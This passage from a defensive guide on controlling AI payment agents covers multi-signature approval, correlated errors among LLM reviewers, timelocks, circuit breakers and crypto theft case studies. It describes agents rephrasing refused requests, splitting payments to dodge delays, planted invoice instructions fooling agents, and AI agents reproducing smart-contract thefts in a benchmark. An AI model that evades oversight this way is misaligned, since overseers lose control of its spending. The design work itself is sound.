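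A stricter safeguard is to record in the request the facts the signers relied on, such as the supplier's bank details, the list of council members or the version of the rules, and to void the approval if any of them changes. Drift's council change voided the first set of stolen approvals. But BlockSec suspects the change also helped the attackers, because people expect administrative requests during a handover and approve them more readily. Frequent requests to replace voided approvals also add to approval fatigue.

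At Drift, one member's signature both created the proposal and counted as the first approval. If proposing hadn't counted as approving, the attackers would have needed one proposer and two other approvers. In a company with three keyholders, though, the same rule leaves no spare keyholder when one is on holiday.

The last procedure probably deserves the most attention, because the decisive action in both thefts was a change of rules rather than a payment. Neither the transaction that Bybit's signers approved nor the transfer of Drift's administrator role moved any money, so a policy requiring one signature below $10,000 and three above it would have required only one for each.

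A designer can start by disabling rule changes that the account doesn't need. Trail of Bits recommends disabling the function that let Bybit's wallet run outside code, and Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler wallet that could only make transfers. For changes that must stay possible, Four Pillars recommends a delay of at least 48 hours. It also criticises a design in which one transaction could list a new token, value it and remove the limits. Each change should need its own approval. The code can also set limits that no administrator can raise, such as a maximum weight for a new token as collateral.

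### When the agent writes the request

In the Bybit theft, and perhaps in the Drift theft too, outsiders controlled the description that the signers relied on. An AI agent normally has this control, because it chooses the action and usually also writes the explanation that its approvers read. If the agent has confused two suppliers, its explanation will contain the same confusion. Five people who read it all see the same false information, though nobody meant to deceive them. This shared cause of error could then be much more common than 1%. If 5% of wrong requests arrive with an explanation that convinces everyone, a 3-of-5 account lets through 5.1% of them, and a 5-of-5 account lets through 5%.

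Building the request from the waiting transaction, not from the agent's summary, is therefore even more important with several approvers. The agent may hold a key for making proposals, but its signature shouldn't count towards *k*, and neither should the signature of a second agent that works from the first one's notes. The agent also shouldn't have access to the approval software, because a coding agent that can publish changes to the company's approval page has the same access that Bybit's attackers had.

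Refusals should last as long as they are relevant. An agent trying to finish its task may rephrase a refused request and send it to somebody else. Although no malice is involved, the effect resembles the repeated attempts on Drift's council. The approval system can prevent this by matching new requests to refused ones by recipient and amount, and showing the earlier refusal to the next approver.

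For an agent, changes to the rules include raising its exposure cap, adding a recipient to its allow-list and giving it a new tool or password. They also include moving a tool to a lower reversibility class and replacing the model that reviews the agent's actions. Most of these look like configuration work, and an agent that helps to run a company's computers may be able to make them without asking anyone. The company should put all of them through its strictest gate. A payments agent has little reason to propose any of them.

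### Several reviewers built on similar models

Human approvers are expensive, so a designer may want to use several AI models instead. How well this works depends on how often the models make the same mistake.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models and found that different models often make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and used different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as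 the models become more capable.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models as judges, which is closer to the work of an approver. Each judge saw two answers to a request and chose the better one. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes contain about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. Ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right about 92% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56. By this measure, the three were worth only 1.4 independent judges. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

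Taking a majority vote doesn't fix this. On a second set of questions, about the safety of answers, a majority vote of those three models was right 68% of the time, compared with their individual average of 71%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. A very different kind of automated judge may not help either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of specialised decision models and language models were mostly on the same items.

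At an approval gate, a majority vote is also the wrong rule for final actions. It is safer to let any reviewer block the action, so that a harmful one gets through only if all of them miss it. For two reviewers with miss rates *a* and *b*, the chance of this is

*a* × *b* + ρ × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*)).

Anthropic's automated reviewer has a miss rate of 11%. Adding a second, equally good reviewer would cut this to 1.2% if the two reviewers' errors were independent, but only to 6.7% if their errors correlated at 0.56. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found a correlation of 0.07 between leading models and small open ones, and the small models were wrong 34% of the time. A second reviewer like that would cut the miss rate to 4.8%, so the weaker model would add more protection than a strong one with correlated errors. But if it was also wrong about a third of the legitimate payments, it would block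 them, and someone would have to resolve those cases.

These correlations come from judging text and may differ for payments. A company can measure its own by giving all its reviewers a few hundred past requests, including known mistakes, and counting how often they miss the same ones. A low average correlation doesn't prove safety. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim built a test in which a subgroup of judges failed together, and the measured correlation fell while the majority's decisions got worse.

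The better option is usually a second reviewer that relies on different evidence. One model could compare the transaction with the user's instruction, while a fixed rule checks the account number against the supplier's record. If the account is new, a person could phone the supplier on a number already on file. A planted sentence in an invoice might fool every model that reads the invoice, but it won't change the supplier's record or the phone number on file. Adding a person who reads the same screen as the model may help much less. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught few of the commands that the automated reviewer missed.

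### Emergencies

Requiring more signatures slows everything, including the response to an attack. Suppose each of five keyholders has a 60% chance of answering within ten minutes at night, independently of the others. The chance of getting one signature within ten minutes is then 99%, but it falls to 91% for two and 68% for three. A project that raises its threshold from two to three could lose about a quarter of its fast responses.

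Drift had required only two signatures and no delay so that it could act quickly. The attackers finished their withdrawals in about 12 minutes, and Drift paused the platform almost two and a half hours after they had taken over. The times don't show how much of that delay went into noticing the theft, deciding what to do, or working around the loss of the administrator role, so the case doesn't prove that a slower council would have done equally well. But the low threshold clearly helped the attackers, and it didn't produce a fast defence.

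The conflict mostly disappears if one person can stop the agent but several must approve restarting it, the same rule that applies to lowering and raising payment limits. Someone who steals a single key can then interrupt the agent but cannot take the money.

Some emergencies require more than a stop. If thieves are draining a contract, for example, the remaining money has to be moved out. The owner can approve that transfer in advance with the full number of signatures, restrict it to one destination the owner controls, and let any two keyholders trigger it. This approval has to stay valid for months, which conflicts with the rule on expiry. The exception is tolerable because anyone who misuses the approval can only send the money to its owner. The keyholders should still renew it whenever the destination or the group of keyholders changes.

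An emergency change to the rules themselves is harder to prepare, because nobody knows beforehand what the repair will be. If the system can be stopped first, the keyholders can review the repair at normal speed. If stopping it would itself cause serious losses, the owner has to choose between a slow repair and a fast route that an attacker could also use, by sending an urgent request for new code.

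## Putting a delay between approval and execution

Several people can approve the same wrong action, and if the action is final, they can't undo it. A timelock keeps an approved action publicly visible for a fixed time before it executes, so somebody can still cancel it. Drift had no such delay, so its attackers could use their stolen approvals immediately.

A delay between approval and execution is useful only if someone reviews the pending action during that time and can cancel it.

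### How a timelock works

OpenZeppelin's *Governance* documents a ready-made timelock, a smart contract that developers can use to control other contracts. An action passes through it in these steps.

1. *Schedule.* An account with the proposer role submits the exact call. The timelock files it under a hash of its content, so nobody can swap in a different action later, and starts a timer that must run for at least the minimum delay.
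2. *Wait.* Everyone can see the call, and nobody can execute it.
3. *Cancel or execute.* An account with the canceller role can cancel the call at any time before execution. Once the timer has run out, an account with the executor role can carry it out. A proposer can schedule a cancelled call again, but the timer restarts.
4. *Expire.* In some timelocks, a call that nobody executes within a grace period lapses.

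Compound, a lending platform on Ethereum, has its token holders vote before these steps begin. Its documentation lists two days for review, three for voting and two in the timelock, so any change takes at least a week. The grace period in the table comes from *Compound V2 Proposal Execution and Timelock* by cursedid0l.

| Right | OpenZeppelin's contract | Compound |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule | Proposers | Anyone, once the vote has passed |
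| Cancel | Cancellers | The author of the proposal, or anyone if the author's voting power falls below the threshold for proposing |
| Execute | Executors, or anyone if the owner allows it | Anyone |
| Expiry | None | 14 days after the wait ends |

An executor can only trigger operations that a proposer has already scheduled, which limits the risk of letting anyone execute. The right to cancel needs more care. OpenZeppelin's contract gives the canceller role to every initial proposer, and OpenZeppelin warns of a "proposer fight", in which a proposer keeps cancelling the operation that would remove it. An AI agent that schedules its own payments should therefore be a proposer without the general right to cancel, so that an attacker who controls the agent can't use that right to block its removal.

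Any change to the delay must itself wait out the current delay. OpenZeppelin's contract accepts a new minimum delay only from itself, so somebody has to schedule the change and wait before it takes effect. Without this rule, a thief with the proposers' keys could set the delay to zero and take the money immediately. With it, shortening a 48-hour delay takes 48 hours, so the thief would save no time compared with scheduling the theft directly. Lengthening the delay can also do damage, since a delay of a hundred years would freeze everything the timelock controls. According to cursedid0l, Compound's timelock accepts only delays between 2 and 30 days.

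Designers should look for two ways around the delay. One is an administrator who can assign roles without waiting. OpenZeppelin's contract can have such an administrator, which is useful during setup, but OpenZeppelin advises giving up the role afterwards. The other is a second route to the same action. OpenZeppelin's *Timelock API Reference* warns users of another version to check which timelock a call came from, because somebody with the right roles could otherwise send it through their own timelock with no delay. A payments agent has the same loophole if it keeps a bank login that lets it send payments without going through the queue.

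### How long the delay has to be

The delay must be longer than

time to notice + time to decide + time to cancel,

with each taken at its worst, including nights, holidays and the day when the first person on call is ill.

Suppose an employee checks an agent's pending payments at 9 a.m. every working day. In the worst case, the agent schedules a bad payment just after Friday's check and Monday is a public holiday. The employee sees it on Tuesday, 96 hours later, then needs three hours to reach the supplier and an hour to get the payment cancelled.

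| How people watch the queue | Notice | Decide and cancel | Delay must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check each working morning | 96 hours | 4 hours | 100 hours |
| Same check, with a timer that runs only from 9 to 5 on working days | 8 working hours | 4 working hours | 12 working hours |
| Alert to people on call at all hours | 1 hour | 1.5 hours | 2.5 hours |

A 48-hour delay would fail in the first row. The working-hours timer in the second row is often the cheapest improvement. With it, a payment scheduled at 10 a.m. on a Tuesday would go out at 2 p.m. on Wednesday, whereas a 100-hour timer would hold it until Saturday. The working-hours timer also works over a ten-day closure at the end of the year, for which 100 hours is too short. OpenZeppelin's timelock counts plain seconds, so a working-hours timer suits a company's own payment software better than a blockchain.

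The person on call at 3 a.m. can't phone the supplier to check a payment, so they should cancel it if they are in doubt. If the payment was correct, cancelling only postpones it, because the agent can schedule it again in the morning.

The designer also needs evidence that people are watching. After its theft, Beanstalk, a project that issues a digital dollar, required each keyholder to publish a signed message confirming they had checked a pending change, according to Beanstalk's *BCM Process*. A keyholder who performs none of these duties across two votes loses the role. A company could go further and stop the timer until someone acknowledges the alert.

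A delay can cost money as well as save it. In the earlier example, where one payment in 1,000 is a $50,000 mistake, the expected loss is $50 per payment. If people cancel half of the mistakes during the delay, the delay saves $25 per payment. For an invoice due in three weeks, waiting costs the payer nothing if the agent schedules the payment early enough. But a trading agent that expects to gain 0.5% on a $50,000 purchase by buying within the hour gives up $250 if the delay lasts longer, which is ten times what the delay saves. That agent needs a low exposure cap instead.

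A longer delay also exposes the buyer to larger random price movements. If a token's price typically moves 4% in a day, it typically moves about 8% in four days, in either direction. The gains and losses average out over many purchases, but a company making one large purchase may not want to take the risk.

### The Compound bug of 2021

On September 29, 2021, Compound executed Proposal 62, which changed how the platform rewards users with its own token, COMP. The new code contained a bug that let some users claim far more than they were due. The proposal had gone through the full process and passed by 729,781 votes to 0 (Compound, 2021). The week's wait had given everyone time to find the bug, and several community members had vetted the change, but none of them found it.

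People noticed the bug soon after it went live, and one of them submitted a fix within hours, but nobody could apply it immediately. The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* quotes the founder, Robert Leshner, as saying that no administrator controls could stop the payouts and that any change needed seven days. Leshner put the worst case at 280,000 COMP. That proved too low because a second contract kept refilling the one that paid out, as Tally, a newsletter on this kind of governance, explained at the time.

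Users had claimed about 168,000 COMP when The Block reported the bug. By mid-October the total was roughly 363,000, of which users had returned 163,000. So more than half of the excess payouts happened while the repair was waiting. Tally valued the unreturned tokens at around $60 million.

The timelock accounts for only two of the seven days, and review and voting took the other five. The wait also did some good, because it left time to cancel a flawed repair. Proposal 63, the first attempt, would have switched off reward claims and broken other companies' software that relied on them. It passed the vote, but its author cancelled it on October 6. A better repair took effect on October 8 according to Compound, or October 9 according to Blockworks.

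### The Beanstalk theft of 2022

Beanstalk let its users vote on changes to its code. An emergency route allowed a change to take effect after only 24 hours if two-thirds of the votes supported it. In April 2022, an attacker used that route to take about $182 million (Morris, 2022, *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto*). The attacker's profit was $76 million (Halborn, *Explained*).

The attacker submitted two proposals that both seemed to donate $250,000 to Ukraine. A little over 24 hours later, the attacker took out a flash loan of about a billion dollars, which the borrower repays within a single transaction. The attacker used it to buy enough voting power to pass the two-thirds mark. Beanstalk's developers put the attacker's share at 67%, while Halborn puts it at 79%. In that same transaction, the attacker approved the proposal, executed it and withdrew the money.

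Beanstalk's delay was in the wrong place. The 24 hours ran between the proposal and the vote, and the vote and execution happened together. During the wait, the proposal looked like a minor request with hardly any support. If the 24 hours had started after the vote, people would have had a day to respond after seeing that a stranger had suddenly won control.

The developers also had a chance to act earlier. On the day of the theft, they told users that these were the first proposals they hadn't known about in advance, and that they had found this odd. But one proposal was readable and harmless, the other looked like a copy of it, and they trusted the voting system to withstand an attack. After the theft, they used their powers as owners to pause the platform and remove the voting system, which they presumably could have done the day before. At Compound, by contrast, people noticed the problem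 and made decisions quickly but had no power to stop the payouts.

The developers attributed the attack to the voting system's lack of protection against flash loans. OpenZeppelin's voting tools provide this protection by counting votes as they stood at an earlier block, so votes borrowed for one transaction don't count. That would have stopped this attack, but not one by somebody who owned two-thirds of the votes or had deceived the people who did.

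Beanstalk kept the 24-hour shortcut when it relaunched, but votes no longer execute changes (Beanstalk Farms, 2022). Five of nine keyholders must sign each change. While the vote is still running, the keyholders check the transaction against its description and cancel it if the two don't match.

### Fast to reduce risk, slow to increase it

After the Compound bug, Tally suggested a fast track with much shorter delays and a higher approval threshold. Beanstalk's emergency route worked this way, and the thief used it six months later. Meeting a high threshold shows that many votes support an action, but it doesn't make the action safe to rush, so the length of the delay should depend on what the action can do.

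Compound's documentation describes such a role, a "pause guardian" that can switch off four functions, such as borrowing, without a vote. It can't switch them back on or stop users from withdrawing or repaying. Paying out rewards isn't among the four functions, which fits Leshner's statement that nobody could stop the payouts. A designer should therefore check that somebody can immediately block every way money can leave.

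For an agent, the rule for lowering and raising payment limits extends to pending payments, recipients and keys.

| One person, at once | Several people, after the delay |
|---|---|
| Cancel a pending payment | Release a pending payment early |
| Lower an exposure cap | Raise a cap |
| Remove a recipient | Add a recipient |
| Revoke a key or a tool | Grant a key or a tool |

Not every repair fits the left column. A member of Compound's community proposed a rollback that would undo a flawed change quickly. Restoring old code is usually safer than installing new code under pressure, because the old code has run before. But Proposal 62 had also fixed an older bug, which a rollback would have brought back. Switching something off can also hurt people. Some of Compound's voters opposed Proposal 63 because they cared more about uninterrupted service than about the remaining tokens. The owner should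 settle these choices in advance and write down which functions one person may stop. Beanstalk's keyholders, for example, may remove functions without a vote if there is a bug or vulnerability, but never for economic reasons, and they must report what they did.

### Holds on bank payments

British rules let banks delay only suspicious payments, because banks can't put every payment in a public queue for two days. Normally the money must reach the recipient's account by the end of the next business day, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 impact assessment*. Since October 30, 2024, the payer's bank has been able to hold a payment for up to four business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer.

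Under the British financial regulator's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (FCA, 2024), the suspicion needs an objective basis in fact, and an unusual payment justifies only a first inquiry. The bank must tell the customer about the delay and may hold the payment only as long as it needs to contact the customer or others, such as the police. It also owes the customer any interest or charges that the delay directly causes, but not the profit from a missed investment.

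A company shouldn't count on this power to catch its agent's mistakes. If an agent sends an honest supplier $50,000 instead of $500, the bank has no fraud to suspect and so no grounds for a hold. A timelock delays everything, which gives people time to become suspicious, but a bank must already be suspicious before it can delay a payment. When the bank asks the customer about a payment, the question must reach a person, not a mailbox that the agent handles.

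Nobody has yet isolated the effect of these holds on fraud. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR’s APP scam policies* (2026) found that losses from scams in which victims are tricked into sending money fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. It attributes much of the fall to a rule that makes banks reimburse victims. That rule took effect on October 7, 2024, three weeks before the power to delay payments, and the evaluation did not cover the delay law. Holds may have contributed, since banks that must reimburse victims have more reason to use them, but the figures can't show how much.

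A company can set a cooling-off period for new recipients. The first payment to a new account is held for one working day and later ones go out at once, so the delay affects few payments but catches typical invoice fraud, in which the account details have just changed. A patient attacker can get the account added early and wait for the period to end, so the company should alert a person when the agent adds the account and include the details the agent wants to use.

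### Front-running and workarounds

Everyone can see in a public queue what the agent is about to do. If a $200,000 purchase of a thinly traded token waits there for two days, other traders can buy first and sell to the agent at a higher price. This risk is a good reason not to put market trades in a public timelock. If the agent has to make such a trade, the scheduled action needs a price limit. The owner can also delay the permission to trade instead of the trade itself. The queue then shows that the agent will soon be allowed to trade up to a certain amount, but not when it will trade or what it will buy.

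A repair waiting in a public queue shows attackers where the flaw is. If the flaw is still secret, somebody should switch off the affected function first and schedule the repair afterwards. Payments in a company's own software are easier to protect, because the company can show the queue only to the people who can cancel them.

Scheduled changes are public partly for users' benefit. OpenZeppelin says that people who disagree with a scheduled change can leave the system or ask the cancellers to stop it. A supplier-payments agent has no such outside users, so its delay prevents a bad payment only if a canceller stops it.

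People also find ways around delays. Firms told the FCA that a customer who trusts a fraudster may make a refused payment through another bank, and the regulator confirmed that a bank may use the hold to persuade the customer not to pay. Frontier Economics found that scam losses on international payments, which the reimbursement rule doesn't cover, rose by £39 million a year. The increase is consistent with fraudsters moving to these less protected payments, but it may have other causes.

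Inside a company, people usually get around the delay by calling everything urgent. An agent can also avoid it by splitting payments or choosing another tool, so the delay, like a cap, has to cover the total paid to a recipient and every route the money can take. The company should count how often staff release payments early, since frequent early releases suggest that the delay covers too many harmless payments. People can also drop a delay for political reasons. In a later dispute over $24 million of COMP, Compound's voters considered a two-day delay on future approvals of funds but dropped it as part of a settlement, according to Blockworks' *Compound considers fee redistribution after $24M COMP truce*.

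### When the plan is out of date

The longer an action waits, the more likely it is to be wrong by the time it executes. OpenZeppelin's contract checks that the timer has run out and that any earlier action it depends on is done, but not whether the reasons for the action still hold. Without an expiry date, somebody can execute a forgotten action months later. At Compound, if the delay is two days and the grace period after it is 14, an action can execute up to 16 days after it enters the queue. For a supplier payment, a grace period of a few hours is probably enough.

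Just before execution, software should recheck the facts the approvers relied on, such as whether the invoice is still unpaid, the supplier's account number is unchanged and the balance is sufficient. If any of these no longer holds, the approval lapses. Suppose an agent schedules an $18,400 payment to a freight company on Friday, and on Monday a colleague pays the same invoice by card. Rechecking the invoice's status prevents the second payment. An agent may also retry a held payment by another route, so it has to count held payments as money already committed.

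Other changes don't appear in any such field. The freight company may have written on Monday that it can't deliver, and only somebody who reads the message will know that the payment no longer makes sense. The agent should have to justify the action again in these cases:

- New messages or documents about the recipient have arrived since the agent scheduled the action.
- Another action in the same plan has failed, or somebody has cancelled it.
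- The agent has lost its session or received new instructions, or a different model has replaced it.

The last case would have covered Lobstar Wilde after its restart. The agent should answer from current records without seeing its earlier explanation, which it might otherwise just repeat. If the agent would no longer propose the payment, the software cancels it. If it still would, the payment goes ahead on its existing approvals, and the agent's answer doesn't count as another approval. If the agent changes the amount or the recipient, the payment needs new approval and must wait out the full delay again.

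Beanstalk applies a version of this rule to its own code. If the keyholders make an emergency change while another proposal is pending, they must cancel the pending transaction and submit it again afterwards. Users don't have to vote again, which saves effort but assumes that the emergency hasn't changed anybody's mind about the proposal. For a payment that can't be reversed, it is safer to ask the approvers again if the emergency involved the same recipient, account or tool.

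## Monitoring and automatic stops

A timelock guards only against actions that it delays. If an agent starts sending money it shouldn't, something has to stop it before the money runs out. A person or program with the right key can trigger a pause. A circuit breaker halts activity automatically when a measured quantity, such as the total paid in an hour, passes a threshold.

### Drain rate and response time

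If money leaves at *r* dollars a minute, the response time is *T* minutes and the agent can reach *V* dollars in all, then

loss ≈ the smaller of *r* × *T* and *V*.

As with caps, *T* is measured from the first harmful action. Suppose a faulty agent loses $2,000 a minute from an account holding $60,000. The account is empty after half an hour, so cutting the company's response time from three hours to one saves nothing. Cutting it to ten minutes saves $40,000.

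Real thefts leave little time to intervene. The thieves at Drift took roughly $24 million a minute for about 12 minutes. If they took it at an even rate, a pause after six minutes would have saved half the money. Bybit's wallet was emptied in less than three minutes. Lobstar Wilde gave away its tokens in a single transaction, so even the fastest stop could not have helped.

| What triggers the stop | Usual speed | Main weakness |
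|---|---|---|
| A fixed threshold | Seconds | Misses harm that stays below it |
| A program that looks for suspicious activity | Seconds | Also stops harmless activity |
| One person on call | Minutes to hours | May be asleep, or a thief may have the key |
| A council | An hour or more | Has to gather enough people |
| A missed check-in, where the agent's permission lapses unless a monitor keeps renewing it | The length of the interval | Any outage of the monitor stops the agent |

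A stop can also be wide or narrow. Elem and Talmon distinguish stops that affect a whole blockchain, one asset, one application, one function or one account. For a company, the equivalents might be every agent, one payment method, one agent, one tool or one recipient. In Elem and Talmon's best-documented cases, stops aimed at a function or an account scored slightly higher for containment than stops that closed an application or a blockchain (an average of 43.5% against 40.4%) and came a little sooner (a median of 90 minutes against 114). These differences are too small to prove that narrow stops work better, but they suggest that a designer can get a quick response without shutting everything down.

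A narrow stop can leave another way to complete the action, though. After a theft in November 2025, Sonic Labs froze the suspected thief's addresses within two hours, but signed permissions still let an unfrozen address transfer 78.5% of the money.

### How quickly people have stopped thefts

Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, studied 181 incidents on the Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain blockchains between April 2018 and April 2022. Of 183 victims, 87 could pause their systems. Only 51 of those did so within 48 hours, 25 of them within six hours and just one within the first hour. The other 36 took more than two days or never did.

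In 103 of the attacks (56%), the attacker placed a program on the blockchain before using it, so its code was public before the theft began and could have served as a warning. For attacks on design flaws, the gap averaged about an hour but varied widely, and in one case it lasted around 25 days. To use the warning, a defender would have had to find the program among many others and work out what it did, and the researchers knew of no tool at the time that could do this fast enough.

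They also fitted a statistical model to the incidents and found that faster pausing and prompt disclosure were associated with less harm. They found no strong evidence of this for prior audits or for merely having a pause function. The sample was small, but the result fits the timing data.

Elem and Talmon's data run to 2026 and cover 705 incidents. They judge that an emergency mechanism could in principle have helped in 601 of them, and somebody used such a mechanism in 130. They verified the timing for 52 cases.

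| Who intervened | Cases | Typical time to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Keyholders | 38 | About 30 minutes |
| A delegated council | 9 | 60–90 minutes |
| A vote or community decision | 5 | Days to weeks |

These times are much shorter than the earlier ones, but they aren't directly comparable because the two studies measured different things. Elem and Talmon measure from the first credible alert, not from the first harmful transaction, so a theft that nobody noticed for three hours could still count as a 30-minute response. Their sample also includes only cases in which somebody intervened. A designer who uses the 30-minute figure should add the time until the first alert and allow for the possibility that nobody responds.

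The medians are also a poor guide to the largest thefts. Fewer than 50 incidents account for about 80% of the losses in the 601 cases, so the value of a stop depends mainly on how well it works in those incidents. Keyholders who took 30 minutes would have acted too late at both Drift and Bybit.

Some responses have been much faster. OpenZeppelin, which sells monitoring, describes an automated watchdog on the Rainbow Bridge, a system for moving assets between blockchains. In August 2022 the watchdog challenged a fraudulent block within 31 seconds, and nobody lost money. The watchdog had time because the bridge left new blocks open to challenge before relying on them. Two years later, people paused another bridge, Ronin, within 40 minutes of the first suspicious transaction.

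### What a faster stop is worth

Elem and Talmon compare emergency mechanisms by their expected cost. For a mechanism *m* and possible incidents *h*,

expected cost(*m*) = standing cost(*m*) + Σ Pr[*h*] × (time(*m*) × damage rate(*h*) + disruption(*m*)).

The standing cost comes from having the power to stop at all, even if nobody uses it. On a blockchain, it is mostly users' distrust of a project that a few people can switch off. Disruption is the harm a stop does to everyone else.

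As written, the formula lets losses grow without limit, so it needs the ceiling *V*. It also counts the cost of disruption only when there is a real incident, although a false alarm disrupts just as much. Both corrections are included in the table, which assumes a 5% chance of an incident each year, $3 million within reach and $50,000 of disruption per stop. A slow theft takes $20,000 a minute and a fast one takes $1 million a minute. The breaker's standing cost is $10,000 of upkeep plus one false alarm a year.

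| Who or what stops it | Standing cost | Response time | Expected yearly cost, slow theft | Expected yearly cost, fast theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | $60,000 | 1 minute | $63,500 | $112,500 |
| One keyholder | $40,000 | 30 minutes | $72,500 | $192,500 |
| Council | $20,000 | 75 minutes | $97,500 | $172,500 |
| Vote | $5,000 | 3 days | $157,500 | $157,500 |

Without the ceiling, the vote would appear to cost more than $4.3 million a year. In the fast theft, all three human options lose the whole $3 million, so a vote ranks above a keyholder only because it is cheaper to maintain. Paying for a faster human response is a waste if the money will be gone before the person can act.

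The standing costs are guesses, and Elem and Talmon warn that nobody can observe them directly. They also assume that a stop causes the same disruption however long it lasts. That may be reasonable for a blockchain's reputation, but it is wrong for a payments agent, because a three-day halt delays many more invoices than a one-hour halt.

Keyholders contained 38.0% on average, councils 54.4% and votes 87.8%, but these success rates are weak evidence that voting, the slowest method, works best. The figure for votes is the average of only five cases, three of them scored at 100%, and most were not attempts to stop a theft in progress. In the Gnosis Chain and Sui cases, for example, a freeze had already secured the money, and the community then decided whether to return it. Elem and Talmon acknowledge this and don't treat the 87.8% as a measure of containment.

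The gap between keyholders and councils is hard to interpret for a similar reason. If projects rely on keyholders in the fastest thefts, most of the money will be gone by the time keyholders act, and their score will be low even if they did everything right. A fair comparison would need thefts of similar speed and size, and nine council cases are too few for that.

### Balancer: the power to pause had expired

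Balancer is a crypto exchange on which users deposit tokens in shared pools. On November 3, 2025, an attacker used a rounding error in one type of pool to take $128.64 million across six blockchains in under 30 minutes, according to *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation* (Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025). The theft may have lasted longer, since security firms quoted in Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) said money was still leaving when they raised the alarm.

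Hypernative, a monitoring company, ran an automatic response system for Balancer. Rekt's *Balancer* reports that the system triggered on every affected network within 20 minutes of the first alert, and that every version 6 pool that Balancer could pause was frozen a minute later. Nobody could pause the version 5 pools, because their fixed pause window had permanently closed. Balancer had put this time limit on pausing its pools so that users would not have to trust the company forever. ForkLog relays Balancer's account that the version 5 pools took most of the damage, while the version 6 pools avoided extensive losses.

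The two versions come close to a natural experiment because the same flaw affected pools with and without a pause. However, the comparison doesn't show how much money the pause saved. AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack* cites Balancer's later count of $45.7 million protected or recovered out of $121.1 million, but the $45.7 million includes money saved by friendly hackers and other emergency actions.

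Users had a legitimate reason to want the power to end, since whoever can pause a pool can also trap their money in it. But an expiry date can pass while the code is still unsafe. Elem and Talmon recommend that the power expire only after a security milestone, such as a formal proof of the code or a long public search for bugs that finds nothing critical. A council's mandate could instead lapse unless users renew it.

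A company's emergency stop can become unusable without anyone noticing. The password needed to revoke an agent's keys may have expired, or the employee who knew the procedure may have left. The company has to test the stop regularly to find out whether it still works.

### Radiant: a pause that did not hold

Radiant Capital, a lending platform on several blockchains, responded much faster than Balancer but still lost the money it was trying to protect. On October 16, 2024, attackers who had infected at least three developers' devices used signatures they had collected to take over Radiant's contracts. The timeline comes from Hacken's *Radiant’s Automated Incident Response Was Not Ready for Access Control Attack*.

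| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:09:18 | The attackers empty Radiant's markets on the Arbitrum blockchain in one transaction |
| 17:09:35 | An automatic response pauses lending on Ethereum |
| 17:09:40 | It pauses lending on BNB Chain |
| 80 seconds later | The attackers take about $18 million on BNB Chain anyway |
| Almost four and a half hours later | Radiant removes the compromised signers |

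The pause blocked the lending contract's ordinary functions but not the attackers' right to replace its code, so they installed their own version and withdrew the money through it. Radiant's software had paused Ethereum, which held $5.9 million, before BNB Chain, which held $18.3 million. The order made no difference here, but it could in a faster attack.

Elem and Talmon describe a coordinated response to the same incident by Radiant's council, with the theft starting at 15:46 and contained on all chains by 17:40. Hacken's times are easier to check because they refer to individual transactions. Whichever times are right, an incident can look contained in a table of response times even though the thieves took another $18 million after the pause.

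Hacken, which sells such software, argues that an automatic response should immediately remove the signers behind a suspicious transaction. That might have saved the money on BNB Chain. But it would also let anyone who can fake the warning signs expel honest signers, so the automatic rule should only suspend signers, and several people should confirm any removal. Radiant Capital's *Post-mortem* reports that any adjustment by the contracts' owner now has to wait 72 hours, and that a separate emergency role with several keyholders can pause the markets. That delay would have stopped the attackers from replacing the code 80 seconds after the pause.

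An agent's owner can make the same mistake by shutting down the agent's program and leaving its keys active. A thief who has copied the wallet key can keep using it while the agent is off. A stop therefore has to block new payments at the wallet or bank first, then disable the keys, the agent's other tools and finally the model.

### AI attackers and copied attacks

AI agents make it cheaper to attack systems that hold money. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on past smart-contract thefts, using copies of the blockchain as it stood at the time. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, scored 43.7% on reproducing the thefts. Over 200 cases, it made $57.4 million in simulated profit at a cost of $2.39 per case, or less than $500 in total. The best score the paper highlights for repairing the flaws was 23.4%.

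The test told the agents which function was flawed and what type of flaw it had, which a real attacker might not know. The agents may also have known some of the thefts from their training data. On the other hand, newer models have overtaken GPT-5.5. The result doesn't show how often an AI would succeed against a system that nobody has robbed before, but at a few dollars per attempt, an attacker can afford many failures.

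Attackers often copy attacks that have succeeded. Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026) found in *GenDetect* that over 69% of the confirmed attacks they analysed closely resembled earlier ones, with combined losses of more than $2 billion. Some copies came within hours or days and others more than a year later. More than 37% of first attacks led to between two and ten copies. One token contract attacked in February 2024 mishandled transfers from an account to itself, and thieves were still exploiting nearly identical flaws in other contracts in 2025.

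A defender can therefore treat somebody else's loss as a warning. A project that runs similar code can pause the affected function before anyone attacks it, and so before *T* starts. Similarly, if a company runs 50 copies of one agent and a planted instruction fools one of them, the other 49 would probably follow it too, so the company should suspend the tool involved for all of them until somebody has checked.

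### Stock markets and Knight Capital

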